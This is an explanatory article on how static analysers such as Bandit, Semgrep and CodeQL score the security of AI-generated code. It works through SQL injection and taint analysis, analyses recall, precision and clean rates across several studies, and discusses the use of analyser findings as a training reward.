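# Static analysers and vulnerability scanners as evaluation and reward signals

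## What static analysers report and how a report becomes a score

A static analyser is a program that searches source code for security weaknesses without running the code. Programmers have long used these tools in the editor, during code review and in automated checks before a change ships. Now that AI models write much code, researchers use the same tools to measure how secure that code is. They do so mainly because an analyser needs neither test inputs nor a running program, so it can check thousands of generated files with little effort.

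A static analyser outputs a list of findings. Each finding is a warning about one place in the code, usually with a message, a line number, a type of weakness and a severity rating. Turning this list into a statement like "this model writes secure code 70% of the time" takes several steps, and researchers make choices at each one.

The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker can use; *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) defines it as one that could expose sensitive information or let an attacker exploit the code. A CWE number identifies a kind of flaw, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting, while a known vulnerability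 in a particular product gets a CVE number, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. Analysers mostly report weaknesses. Whether a weakness amounts to a vulnerability depends on the rest of the program, which the analyser may not have.

### One SQL injection, unsafe and repaired

A short example of SQL injection (CWE-89) illustrates this. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The Python function below looks up an account by a name that a website visitor supplies.

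```python
def find_account(request, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM accounts WHERE name = '%s'" % name
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

The second line pastes the visitor's text into the query. For most names nothing goes wrong. But a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark that the programmer opened and adds a condition that every row satisfies, and the database hands back the address of somebody the visitor never named. The repair is short:

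```python
def find_account(request, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM accounts WHERE name = %s"
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query, [name])
        return cursor.fetchone()
```

Now the query text is fixed, and the program passes the name separately as a parameter. The database library does the quoting, so whatever the visitor typed is treated only as a name. Both versions follow an example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a help page for the analyser CodeQL. The page also lists a third variant as vulnerable. It differs from the safe version only in the two quotation marks that the programmer types around the placeholder, which clash with the quotes that most libraries insert themselves.

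Taint analysis is a common way to find flaws of this kind. The *Taint analysis overview* for the analyser Semgrep describes its parts. Untrusted ("tainted") data enters at a source, and propagators, such as assignments and function calls, carry it onward. A sanitiser is a check or transformation that makes the data safe, and a sink is a place where tainted data does harm. The analyser reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

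In the unsafe function, the source is `name`, because the web framework fills it from the visitor's request. The `%` operator builds a new string from `name`, the assignment stores that string in `query`, and `query` reaches the sink, the first argument of `execute`. Following the value through `%` requires taint tracking. Ordinary data-flow analysis, according to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, follows a value only as long as it stays the same. If `y = x + 1` and `x` is untrusted, it highlights uses of `x` but not of `y`. Taint tracking also follows values derived from the original. The repaired function has no such path, because the text that reaches the sink is a constant and `name` goes into a different argument.

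Neither version contains a sanitiser. The code would need one if the visitor chose the table instead of the name, because databases accept parameters for values but not for table names. The programmer might then compare the input with a fixed list of permitted tables, and the analyser would need a rule that recognises this comparison as a sanitiser. Somebody has to write the list of such rules, and the results depend on it. Semgrep treats any expression that matches a sanitiser pattern as clean, so a missing entry makes it warn about safe code and a wrong entry makes it miss unsafe code. Lists of sources and sinks have the same problem. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Alecci and colleagues, who found that even FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser, makes both kinds of error because its fixed lists don't account for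 an application's purpose.

### Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL

Three analysers are common in research on AI-written code, and they differ considerably in how much of the program they take into account.

Bandit, which PyCQA maintains, checks only Python. According to the project's page, *Bandit*, it parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, in which every call, assignment and string is a node, and runs small plugins over the nodes. The plugin for SQL injection, documented in *B608*, matches strings that resemble SQL statements and that the code assembles from pieces. It does not check where the pieces came from, so it would flag the unsafe function above, but also a function that only ever received names from a constant in the same file. Bandit compensates with a confidence rating, which is low for string building alone and medium if the string is also in a call to `execute`. The sample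 finding in the documentation, for an assignment much like the one above, has medium severity and low confidence.

A Semgrep rule looks like the code it should match. Semgrep parses the rule and the source code with the same parser, as its *Stop grepping code* describes, and then searches the source code's syntax tree for the rule's tree. A rule can include placeholders for arbitrary expressions and an ellipsis for parts that don't matter. Such rules don't track where data came from, so Semgrep also has taint rules. The free version tracks data only within a single function, while the paid version can follow it from one function to another.

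Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* tells users to "expect both false positives and false negatives." The engine considers every potential path through the code, including ones that can never occur, and it may lose track of data that moves through arrays or pointers. It ignores constructs it doesn't support, without raising an error.

GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes how CodeQL first turns a program into a database. An extractor reads each source file and writes tables (for Java, one table holds every expression and another every statement), along with graphs of how data and control move through the program. CodeQL then runs queries written in a language called QL against the database and turns the results into messages at particular lines. Queries can track data flow locally, within one function, or globally, across functions and through object properties. Global analysis takes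 longer, so a query needs narrower sources and sinks to stay practical.

A 2024 GitHub exchange, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, shows the difference between these designs. A user complained that Bandit flagged a function that built an SQL string and CodeQL did not. Someone from the CodeQL side replied that the function only created and returned a string. CodeQL reports a flaw only if user-controlled data goes into the string and the string reaches a place that executes it, and the code in the report contained neither. When the user supplied more code, it showed that the program relied on Pandas, a data-handling library whose tables CodeQL did not yet model. The respondent guessed that Bandit's looser method yields more results and "probably also more false positives".

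Both tools worked as designed, and which was right depends on code outside the function. This matters especially for AI evaluation, because in many benchmarks the model writes a short, standalone piece of code. A function on its own may have no visible caller and therefore no visible source. A pattern matcher can still flag it, but a data-flow query may have no starting point.

The tools also differ in what they need to run. Bandit needs a Python file that parses. Semgrep needs source files and a set of rules. CodeQL works directly from the source for Python and other interpreted languages. According to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages*, it can now also analyse C, C++, C#, Java and Rust without building the program, but Go, Kotlin and Swift still require a build. GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages* warns that skipping the build can make results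 less accurate for C and C++ code that relies on custom macros or many external dependencies, and for Java projects that generate some of their code during the build.

Generated code often does not compile, so this requirement can affect the score. Shahid and colleagues asked ten models for C and C++ programs and ran CodeQL on a database containing only the files that compiled. This excluded empty files and files with syntax errors, and Gemini, Llama 2 and CodeLlama lost the most files. The paper defines its share of vulnerable files as vulnerable files divided by generated files. A generated file that doesn't compile therefore counts in the denominator but can never count in CodeQL's numerator, so each one slightly lowers the model's measured share of vulnerable files.

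### From findings to rates

To measure how accurate an analyser is, researchers need labels from another source, usually human experts or attacks on the running program. As an invented example, suppose experts review 100 programs written by one model and judge 40 insecure and 60 secure. Two analysers then scan all 100.

| | Analyser A | Analyser B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged (true positives) | 20 | 20 |
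| Insecure and passed (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Secure and flagged (false positives) | 5 | 20 |
| Secure and passed (true negatives) | 55 | 40 |
| Recall | 20/40 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Precision | 20/25 = 80% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Clean rate | 75/100 = 75% | 60/100 = 60% |

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. The clean rate is the share of all programs on which the analyser reports nothing. It is the only one of the three that doesn't require labels, which largely explains its popularity. Papers often report it as a "security rate".

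Analyser B's clean rate is 60%, exactly the true share of secure programs, even though B is wrong about 40 of the 100. Analyser A makes only 25 mistakes and yet paints the model 15 points too secure. The reason is simple arithmetic. The clean programs are the false negatives plus the true negatives, and the secure programs are the false positives plus the true negatives, so

clean rate − true secure share = (false negatives − false positives) / all programs.

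False alarms and missed vulnerabilities offset each other in the clean rate, so a rate close to the truth may mean that the tool makes few mistakes or that it makes many of both kinds. The clean rate can still rank two models correctly if the errors affect both alike. That could well be so for some pairs of models, but nobody can check it without the labels that the clean rate was supposed to make unnecessary.

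Precision also has to be compared with the share of all programs that are insecure. If 40% of a model's programs are insecure, an analyser that flagged programs at random would have a precision of about 40%, so B's 50% is a weak result. Lunghi and colleagues make this comparison, treating a flag as informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general.

Before a report can be scored, someone has to decide which findings count. Bandit's documentation includes a medium-severity, low-confidence warning about a possible SQL injection. When Lunghi and colleagues used Bandit to guide models, they kept only findings of medium or higher severity and confidence, which excludes this warning. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) gives every finding a weight. It deducts 20 points from a program's score for the same warning and 3 points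 for a missing docstring or any other breach of coding style, so seven style breaches lower the score more than the possible SQL injection does.

Many benchmarks build each task around one CWE. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label programs only for the weakness that the task targets. If an analyser flags something else in the same program, such labels can't show whether that finding is correct.

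### Scoring, repair and reward

Researchers do three things with findings, and an error in a finding has different consequences in each.

In the simplest use, scoring, a model writes code, an analyser scans it, and the findings go into a table for people to read. Shahid and colleagues had each model answer 84 prompts twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once under an instruction to write secure code, then scanned the results with CodeQL and two other analysers. The models never received the findings, so a wrong finding could mislead readers of the paper but could not change the models.

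In a repair round, the findings go back to the model. Blyth and colleagues ran Bandit and Pylint, a general code-quality checker, on Python programs written by GPT-4o, inserted each selected message at the line it concerned, and asked for a corrected program. They kept the new version if it scored at least as well as the old one, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. Lunghi and colleagues intervene earlier, with a harness that runs the analyser after each line the model completes. If there is a finding, the harness deletes the code back to a point before the flagged line, gives the model the message in a code comment or in the prompt, and lets it continue.

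Blyth and colleagues give an example of such a round. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows of a database table and pastes the table's name into the query. Bandit flagged it as a possible SQL injection. The model's rewrite puts a placeholder where the table name was and passes the name as a parameter, which is the textbook repair from the account example. This removes the string building that triggered Bandit, but the database is SQLite, which does not accept a placeholder for a table name, so the query fails every time. The loop guards against this by giving a program that fails its tests a score of minus infinity, but the paper presents the rewrite as a step forward. A false positive can do similar damage by prompting the model to change code that was fine.

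The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The training program samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and gives each a numerical reward. It then updates the model's internal weights so that answers with high rewards become more probable and answers with low rewards less so. Suppose the reward is 1 for a program without findings and 0 for any other. If the policy produces four programs and the analyser flags one, the average reward is 0.75. In a common scheme, the update depends on how far each reward is from that average. The three clean programs are each 0.25 above it, so the update pushes their probabilities up a little. The flagged program is 0.75 below it, so the update pushes its probability down harder. As the training program repeats this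 over many prompts, the policy gradually produces more of whatever received high rewards.

No step in this procedure directly checks whether a program is secure. With analyser A from the table, 75 of the 100 programs would earn the full reward, and the update would make all of them more probable, including the 20 that are insecure. It would also make 5 secure programs less probable because the analyser flagged them. The change in the weights remains after training ends and affects code that nobody runs an analyser on, whereas a bad repair damages only one program.

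### How common the practice is

Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed 2025 papers from leading software engineering journals and conferences and found nine on secure code generation. Eight of these scored the code with static analysers, and four of those eight involved no human inspection. The ninth, by Zhao and colleagues, relied on human inspection alone.

Five papers used both CodeQL and Bandit. The survey's list of tools shows only four for Bandit because it files one of the papers under a different purpose. Three papers used SonarQube, a general code-quality analyser, and focused more on quality than on security. Apart from these three, every paper in the group that used an analyser used both CodeQL and Bandit. None of the nine papers used Semgrep. The survey also covered papers on detecting vulnerabilities, in which tools mostly prepared code for a model to read.

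Nine papers is a small group, and Firouzi and Ghafari note that security conferences, which they left out, may show a different pattern. Still, it's hard to find comparisons of tool verdicts with human ones in this literature, and these would show how far to trust the scores. The survey doesn't count the papers that measured the difference, but it reports that authors rarely explain it and describes three papers that had both kinds of verdict.

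Fu and colleagues, who studied Copilot-generated code in GitHub projects, had two reviewers inspect the code that remained after filtering. The reviewers agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, with 1 as the maximum), but Fu and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed with the tools. Tony and colleagues reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL by hand and removed the false positives. This check can't find weaknesses that the tools missed, and with the false positives removed, nothing offsets those misses, so the clean rate can only err towards making the model look safer. Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if a human reviewer, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it. This method misses fewer flaws, but every false alarm from either tool counts as a flaw in the score.

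Firouzi and Ghafari compared the results of Semgrep and CodeQL with human labels on 1,080 programs generated by GPT-4o. Semgrep agreed with the labels only 65% of the time, and CodeQL only 61%.

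## Missed weaknesses and false alarms in AI-written code

Those agreement figures are less impressive than they look. The human reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, so a tool that reported nothing would have agreed with them 61% of the time. Recall and precision are better measures of what the two analysers contributed.

### Verdicts from human readers

The 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari used come from an earlier experiment by Bruni and colleagues, in which GPT-4o answered 108 Python tasks ten times each, criticising and revising its own code. Each task targets one weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of especially dangerous weakness types. The labels rest mostly on the judgement of one reviewer, who read all 1,080 programs and decided whether the target weakness was present. A second reviewer independently read 108 of them, one per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly,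 with a kappa of 0.94.

About 420 of the programs (39%) had the target weakness. CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, which means it caught about 140 of the insecure programs and wrongly flagged about 70 secure ones. Semgrep had a recall of 54% and a precision of 52%, so it caught about 230 but wrongly flagged about 210. Semgrep's clean rate of 60% was close to the true 61% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. CodeQL's clean rate was too high, at 80%, because it missed about four times as many programs as it wrongly flagged.

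These counts don't match the paper's own agreement figures. By these counts, CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 68% of the programs and Semgrep on 63%, but the paper reports 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, which puts Semgrep ahead. The recall and precision figures are consistent with the clean rates, so they are probably safer to use.

Running both tools catches only slightly more insecure programs than running the better one alone. Both tools flagged the same 30% of insecure programs, so Semgrep caught most of what CodeQL caught. If a finding from either tool is enough to flag a program, recall is 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%, and about half of the flagged programs are secure.

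CodeQL did far worse in a smaller check by Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), whose paper *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* examines techniques for making models write safer code. One of the models was Mistral-7B trained with SVEN, a technique that uses examples of secure and insecure code. AI judges gave this model much lower security scores than the static analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer did, so the researchers checked a random sample of its programs by hand.

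| | CodeQL | Bandit | Bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Insecure and passed | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Secure and flagged | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Secure and passed | 21 | 19 | 15 |

Dai and colleagues write that they sampled 44 programs, but the counts for each tool add up to 42. The two missing programs would hardly change the results, and the small number of insecure programs matters more because it makes the recall estimates imprecise. CodeQL caught 2 out of 21, a recall of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 29%. Bearer's recall of 43% has an interval of about 24% to 64%. CodeQL still clearly missed most of the weaknesses in this set of programs.

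CodeQL did well in another hand check. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tested whether small, targeted changes to a model's weights make it write safer code, and scored the output with CodeQL. To check the scores, they inspected 40 generated programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They agreed with CodeQL on 37. It had raised one false alarm and missed two weaknesses, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%.

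### Verdicts from running the code

Human review is slow and fallible, so some researchers run security tests instead. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, collected 899 tasks with both functional and security tests. Of 38,774 generated programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test. The researchers also ran Bandit, Semgrep, and the C and C++ tools Cppcheck and Flawfinder. They counted a finding only if it concerned the kind of weakness the task was about. Together, the four tools flagged 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones.

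The tools gave almost no information about whether a program was secure. Applied to the totals above, these rates mean that about 43% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 37% of all working programs and about 37% of the programs that passed all four tools.

Lunghi and colleagues compared Semgrep and Bandit findings with each benchmark's own security check, again only for programs that worked. SecEvalPlus is a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of those. On BaxBench, where the model writes a small web server that is then tested with attacks, the analysers flagged 32% of the exploitable servers written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Flagged servers were no more likely to be exploitable than working servers overall (39% against 41%), so the flag was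 not a useful warning.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for weaknesses in code that analysers had already passed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files and kept the 654 on which neither tool reported anything. An AI agent running on the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-nano then read each file five times and named possible weaknesses. The researchers kept those named in at least three readings, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent wrote and ran tests for each one in an isolated container, also five times.

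At least three of the five runs confirmed 120 of the 394 suspicions. These were in 83 of the 654 files (12.7%). Including another 20 with partial support raises the total to 95 files (14.5%). The agent could not trigger 208 suspicions and reached no conclusion on the other 46.

The true share of exploitable programs among those that pass could be higher or lower than one in eight in this collection. It could be higher because nobody tested the 419 files in which the first agent found nothing suspicious, and a failed attack doesn't prove that code is safe. It could be lower because both agents ran on the same model, so the second may have shared the first one's mistakes, and no human checked the verdicts. For example, the agents confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that this often only means showing that the random number generator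 isn't a cryptographic one. Whether that is a problem depends on what the program does with the numbers.

The study also includes less AI-written code than its subject suggests. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 are in files from RedCode, a benchmark of deliberately risky code for testing AI agents. Another 12 are from CyberNative, a collection of intentionally vulnerable examples and the only source described as AI-generated. The other two are from SecurityEval, whose files most closely resemble ordinary programming tasks, and where the second agent rejected or could not confirm the other 35 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The study therefore shows that exploitable code can pass both tools, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens when a model writes ordinary code.

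### Why the figures differ so much

The table collects the results that allow both recall and precision. For BaxBench it leaves out one model that produced only 12 working servers.

| Study and analyser | Reference verdict | Share insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | Human, one CWE per task | 39% | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | Human, one CWE per task | 39% | 54% | 52% |
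| Dai and colleagues, CodeQL | Human | 50% | 10% | 100% (2 of 2) |
| Dai and colleagues, Bandit | Human | 50% | 14% | 60% |
| Dai and colleagues, Bearer | Human | 50% | 43% | 60% |
| Sun and colleagues, CodeQL | Human | 52% | 90% | 95% |
| Rahman and colleagues, four tools | Security tests | 37% | 15% | 43% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep or Bandit, SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
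| Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep or Bandit, BaxBench | Attacks on the server | 41–61% | 32–42% | 39–68% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep or Bandit, RiskyPy | AI judge | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

The tools alone can't explain why recall ranges from 4% to 94%. The last three rows cover the same two analysers and differ mainly in their tasks, though the reference verdict also changes. Many of the weaknesses that SecEvalPlus targets have no visible pattern for an analyser to match. RiskyPy, by contrast, includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. This nearly guarantees high recall, but the high recall comes with many false alarms. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the tools flagged 94% of the insecure programs on RiskyPy, but the published rates imply that they also flagged about 86% of the secure ones.

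Two of the bad results also rely on tasks from the same benchmark, SecCodePLT, so they aren't quite independent evidence. Rahman and colleagues took 819 of their 899 tasks from it, and Dai and colleagues drew their sample from an extended version. If analysers happen to do unusually badly on its tasks, both results would reflect that.

Preparation explains much of CodeQL's good result. Sun and colleagues used 41 CodeQL rules, 29 of them official and 12 written for particular scenarios by the creators of earlier benchmarks. Manual inspection of the original benchmark's rules had already found one false positive and one false negative, and the CodeQL team had fixed both. The main test prompts included package declarations, variable definitions and function signatures, and the researchers discarded any output that did not compile. CodeQL therefore had rules for the weakness in question and enough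 surrounding code to apply them. This is a fair way to use an analyser, and it suggests that a score from a narrow, well-checked benchmark deserves more trust than the other studies imply. It doesn't show that CodeQL would do as well on any code a model might write.

The recall of 90% also depends on how the researchers drew the sample. CodeQL had flagged half of their 40 programs, but in their main test it flagged only about 30% of the unmodified models' programs. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 such programs. At the sample's rates, 95% of the flagged programs (285) and 2 in 20 of the unflagged ones (70) would be insecure. CodeQL would then catch 285 of 355 insecure programs, a recall of 80%. If it flagged only 5% of all programs, the same rates would give a recall of 33%. Precision doesn't depend on the share of programs flagged in the sample, because it is calculated only from the flagged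 ones.

Even so, sampling can't explain the whole gap. In the sample of Sun and colleagues, 2 of the 20 programs that CodeQL passed were insecure. Dai and colleagues found 19 of 40, and the figures from Firouzi and Ghafari imply roughly a third. With only 20 programs, the true share behind "2 of 20" could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, but it is unlikely to be as high as one half.

The findings may also depend on who did the checking. Sun and colleagues were validating the tool on which their own results depended, whereas Dai and colleagues started out suspecting that CodeQL was missing weaknesses. Reviewers could easily judge a borderline program either way, particularly if they already know what the tool reported. A larger random sample, checked by reviewers who don't see the tool's output, would settle more than any of these studies can.

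### Where missed weaknesses come from

Both kinds of error also occur with human-written code, and their causes are mostly well understood. Pourleyli and colleagues cite work by Bennett and colleagues on improving Semgrep as evidence that no single analyser finds all vulnerabilities and that even several tools together miss many. Blyth and colleagues mention a study in which Reynolds and colleagues catalogued 27 patterns of false positives across three commercial analysers.

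The simplest reason a tool misses a weakness is that it has no rule for it. In the 1,355 files that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned, neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported any cases of CWE-916, the use of a password hash that takes too little computation. The second agent confirmed nine cases in files that both tools had passed. Dai and colleagues also found that Bandit missed this weakness in programs where another analyser reported it. A different rule set might well catch it, so such a gap comes from a tool's particular configuration rather than from static analysis itself.

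CodeQL's rules don't cover the whole CWE list, and Dai and colleagues note that even the rules for a weakness it does cover can be incomplete. The fixed lists of sources and sinks often have gaps too. For example, CodeQL did not yet model Pandas tables. A short standalone function may not contain the source at all.

Other weaknesses are things the programmer left out. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a function that hashes a user's password with SHA-256 but adds no salt, a random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. The function compiles, returns a hash and passes its unit test, but a rule that searches for dangerous lines has nothing to match. The same is true of a missing permission check or missing input validation. Rahman and colleagues regard such omissions as the main type of weakness in their programs, which would partly explain the recall of 15%.

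Some missing checks are easier to detect than others. One of the two weaknesses that CodeQL missed in Sun and colleagues' study was in a C program that allocates memory and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded. The required check is nearly always the same, so someone could write a rule for it. A rule for permissions is much harder to write, because the analyser would need a specification of who is allowed to do what, and the code often doesn't include one.

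Code can also contain a security check that doesn't work. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a function that redirects website visitors and is meant to keep them on one domain. GPT-4o had added a test of the address, but the test doesn't reliably keep visitors on the domain because it never validates the hostname itself. The model often offered this code as secure, and the static analysers reported nothing. Once a prompt mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found and repaired the remaining problems. An analyser that looks only for the presence of a check may not distinguish this function from a safe one, and even a human reviewer has to think about which addresses the test lets through.

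### Where false alarms come from

Analysers raise false alarms partly because they are designed to miss as little as possible. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), a paper on filtering analyser findings with language models, many analysers, like Semgrep, treat every path through a program as possible, so they report flows that can never happen. The paper gives an example from the security organisation OWASP, in which an analyser would have to interpret operations on a list to determine that the code is safe.

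Sun and colleagues found a similar false alarm, in which CodeQL flagged a C program for writing a number into a text buffer with a function that doesn't check the buffer's size. Such functions are a classic cause of memory errors. The buffer can't overflow here, because the number is always between 0 and 1, the program prints it with two decimals, and the buffer holds 100 characters. CodeQL recognised the risky function but did not determine how long the text could be.

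An analyser can also raise a false alarm when it doesn't recognise a sanitiser, such as a programmer's own clean-up function. This could be a particular problem in evaluations of AI-written code, since a model may solve the same security problem differently each time and the rule writer can't anticipate every version. None of the studies above measures how often this happens.

In other cases, the tool describes the code correctly but flags something the task requires. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its own machine so that the benchmark's tests can reach it, and a Semgrep rule flags this setting. The warning might be useful on a developer's laptop, but in BaxBench a program without the setting would fail. The rule can't account for this because the requirement is in the task description and Semgrep analyses only the code.

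Some apparent false alarms may be correct. Firouzi and Ghafari note that both analysers often reported weaknesses other than the one a task targets, and their reviewers did not check for those. If such a finding counted as a flag on a program the reviewers had labelled secure, it would lower the measured precision even if it was correct. Requiring the reported type to match the expected one, as Rahman and colleagues do, avoids some of this, but a real weakness reported under an unexpected type then counts as a miss.

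### When it is unclear what counts as a miss

All these error rates assume that someone can tell which programs are insecure. This can be difficult, as in an example that Dai and colleagues use to criticise CodeQL. The task was to write a function that runs a given backup script and logs its start time, end time and exit status to a file. The model's function checks that the script exists and then runs it with `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`. CodeQL reported nothing, even with GitHub's extended rules for command injection (CWE-78). Dai and colleagues count this as a miss because the function executes a script from the user without checking it for malicious commands.

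But the task is to run the script, so every correct solution has to do it. It's not obvious how a check would recognise malicious commands, since a backup script may have good reasons to copy, overwrite and delete files. The label CWE-78 is also questionable. It covers input that changes a command because the program fails to neutralise special characters, but here the program passes the script's name as a separate argument rather than pasting it into a command line. If the function belongs to an administrator's own toolkit, it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

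There is also a case that the code is insecure. If the name comes from a visitor to a website, that visitor can choose which script the server runs. A careful programmer would then accept only scripts from an approved list, and the function could still do its job. Whether the code is insecure therefore depends on who calls it, which neither the task nor the function shows. It is unsurprising that CodeQL reported nothing, since the function has no visible source of untrusted data.

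It seems more accurate to call this program undecided than a false negative. A benchmark could settle this by stating where the name comes from. If Dai and colleagues applied an equally strict standard to their hand-checked sample, some of CodeQL's 19 misses may also be undecided, though probably too few to raise its recall from 10% to a good level.

Security tests don't remove the problem either. Some of the tests that Rahman and colleagues ran enforce a limit that the prompt doesn't mention. This is true of 98% of the tasks for CWE-770 (allocating resources without a limit). A program that fails such a test counts as insecure, but both the model that wrote it and an analyser that reads only the code would have had to guess the limit.

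How much people agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. The reviewers for Firouzi and Ghafari looked for one named weakness in each program and reached a kappa of 0.94. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts the broader question of whether each of 50 programs from RiskyPy contained any vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. The experts agreed on only 33 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.36. The first judged 20 programs insecure and the second judged 33, and 18 programs were on both lists. An analyser that flagged the same programs as the first expert would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 55% when scored against the second expert's labels.

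## How a security score changes with the analyser

A published clean rate measures how often a model's code triggers none of the rules in one tool, with one set of settings, on one set of tasks. Readers understandably mistake it for the share of programs that are secure. A safer model can raise the rate, but so can a different analyser, a shorter list of rules or a decision to ignore low-severity findings.

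### From Copilot to CyberSecEval

The best-known early example is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (August 2021), in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as the programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious way of finishing it could introduce a particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

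This figure is more reliable than a plain clean rate. CodeQL checked the programs where it could, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. They set CodeQL to look only for the weakness each scenario targeted, and they counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained that weakness. They preferred to take scenarios from CodeQL's examples and documentation, so the tool was often well prepared to analyse the code.

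The 40% figure is also easy to misquote. The scenarios make mistakes likely, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Copilot's everyday output is vulnerable, and the researchers did not test whether the programs worked. Copilot was a technical preview at the time. GitHub announced a better model for it in February 2023, and *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the experiment with a newer version. People still quote the old figure, including in a commentary that Communications of the ACM published when it reprinted the original paper.

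Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) replaced human review in the scoring with the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser with 189 rules for 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. Some rules are written for Semgrep, some for weggli (a search tool for C and C++), and others are plain text patterns. The detector can also handle code that doesn't parse, which is useful with model output.

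The same detector selects the tasks by searching open-source projects for insecure code, and each finding becomes a test. In one version, the model under test gets the ten lines before the insecure line and continues from there. In the other, a language model turns the code into a written instruction, and the model under test writes the program from scratch. The detector then scans the answers. CyberSecEval's "pass rate" is a clean rate, the share of answers without a finding. It averaged about 70% across seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models.

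To check the detector, Meta's researchers labelled 50 completions per language by hand and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Both are high compared with most of the figures in the previous section. But the researchers had used the detector to choose the tasks, so the 79% measures recall only on patterns for which it already had a rule. The detector also looks for insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, and it is easier to confirm that a program calls a risky function than that an attacker could exploit the call.

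Meta later used the detector in Code Shield, a filter that can block insecure code before it reaches the user. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives the same 96% and 79% and describes the same check of 50 completions per language, although the detector by then covered seven languages instead of eight. Meta appears to have reused the 2023 measurement.

The 79% may not carry over to other code. Shahid and colleagues ran Code Shield, CodeQL and a commercial analyser, Snyk Code, on the C and C++ programs that their ten models had written. Their published counts add up to 368 files flagged by CodeQL and 79 by Code Shield, out of roughly 1,600. If only half of CodeQL's flags were correct, at least 184 files would be insecure, and Code Shield's recall would be at most 43%.

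*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) takes a similar approach to Pearce and colleagues. It uses CodeQL for some of the CWE Top 25, but uses GPT-4o instead of manual review for weaknesses that static analysis handles badly.

### How a poor analyser can give the right answer

The error in a clean rate depends on the balance between misses and false alarms, as in the invented example of analysers A and B. Published studies usually report recall and precision instead of raw counts, so expressing the relationship in those terms is useful.

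Take the insecure programs that an analyser flags. As a share of all programs, they are the insecure share times the recall. They are also the flagged share times the precision. Both products describe the same programs, so

flagged share = insecure share × recall ÷ precision,

and the clean rate is one minus the flagged share.

For Firouzi and Ghafari's data, the formula gives a flagged share of 0.39 × 0.54 ÷ 0.52 = 40% for Semgrep and 0.39 × 0.34 ÷ 0.67 = 20% for CodeQL. The remaining 60% and 80% match the published clean rates.

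The formula also shows how Semgrep came so close to the true clean rate of 61%. When recall and precision are equal, they cancel out, and the clean rate is correct however low they both are. A tool that ignored the code and flagged 39% of files at random would have a recall of 39%, because it would flag 39% of the insecure files, and a precision of 39%, because 39% of all files are insecure. It would report a clean rate of 61%, closer to the truth than either real tool's.

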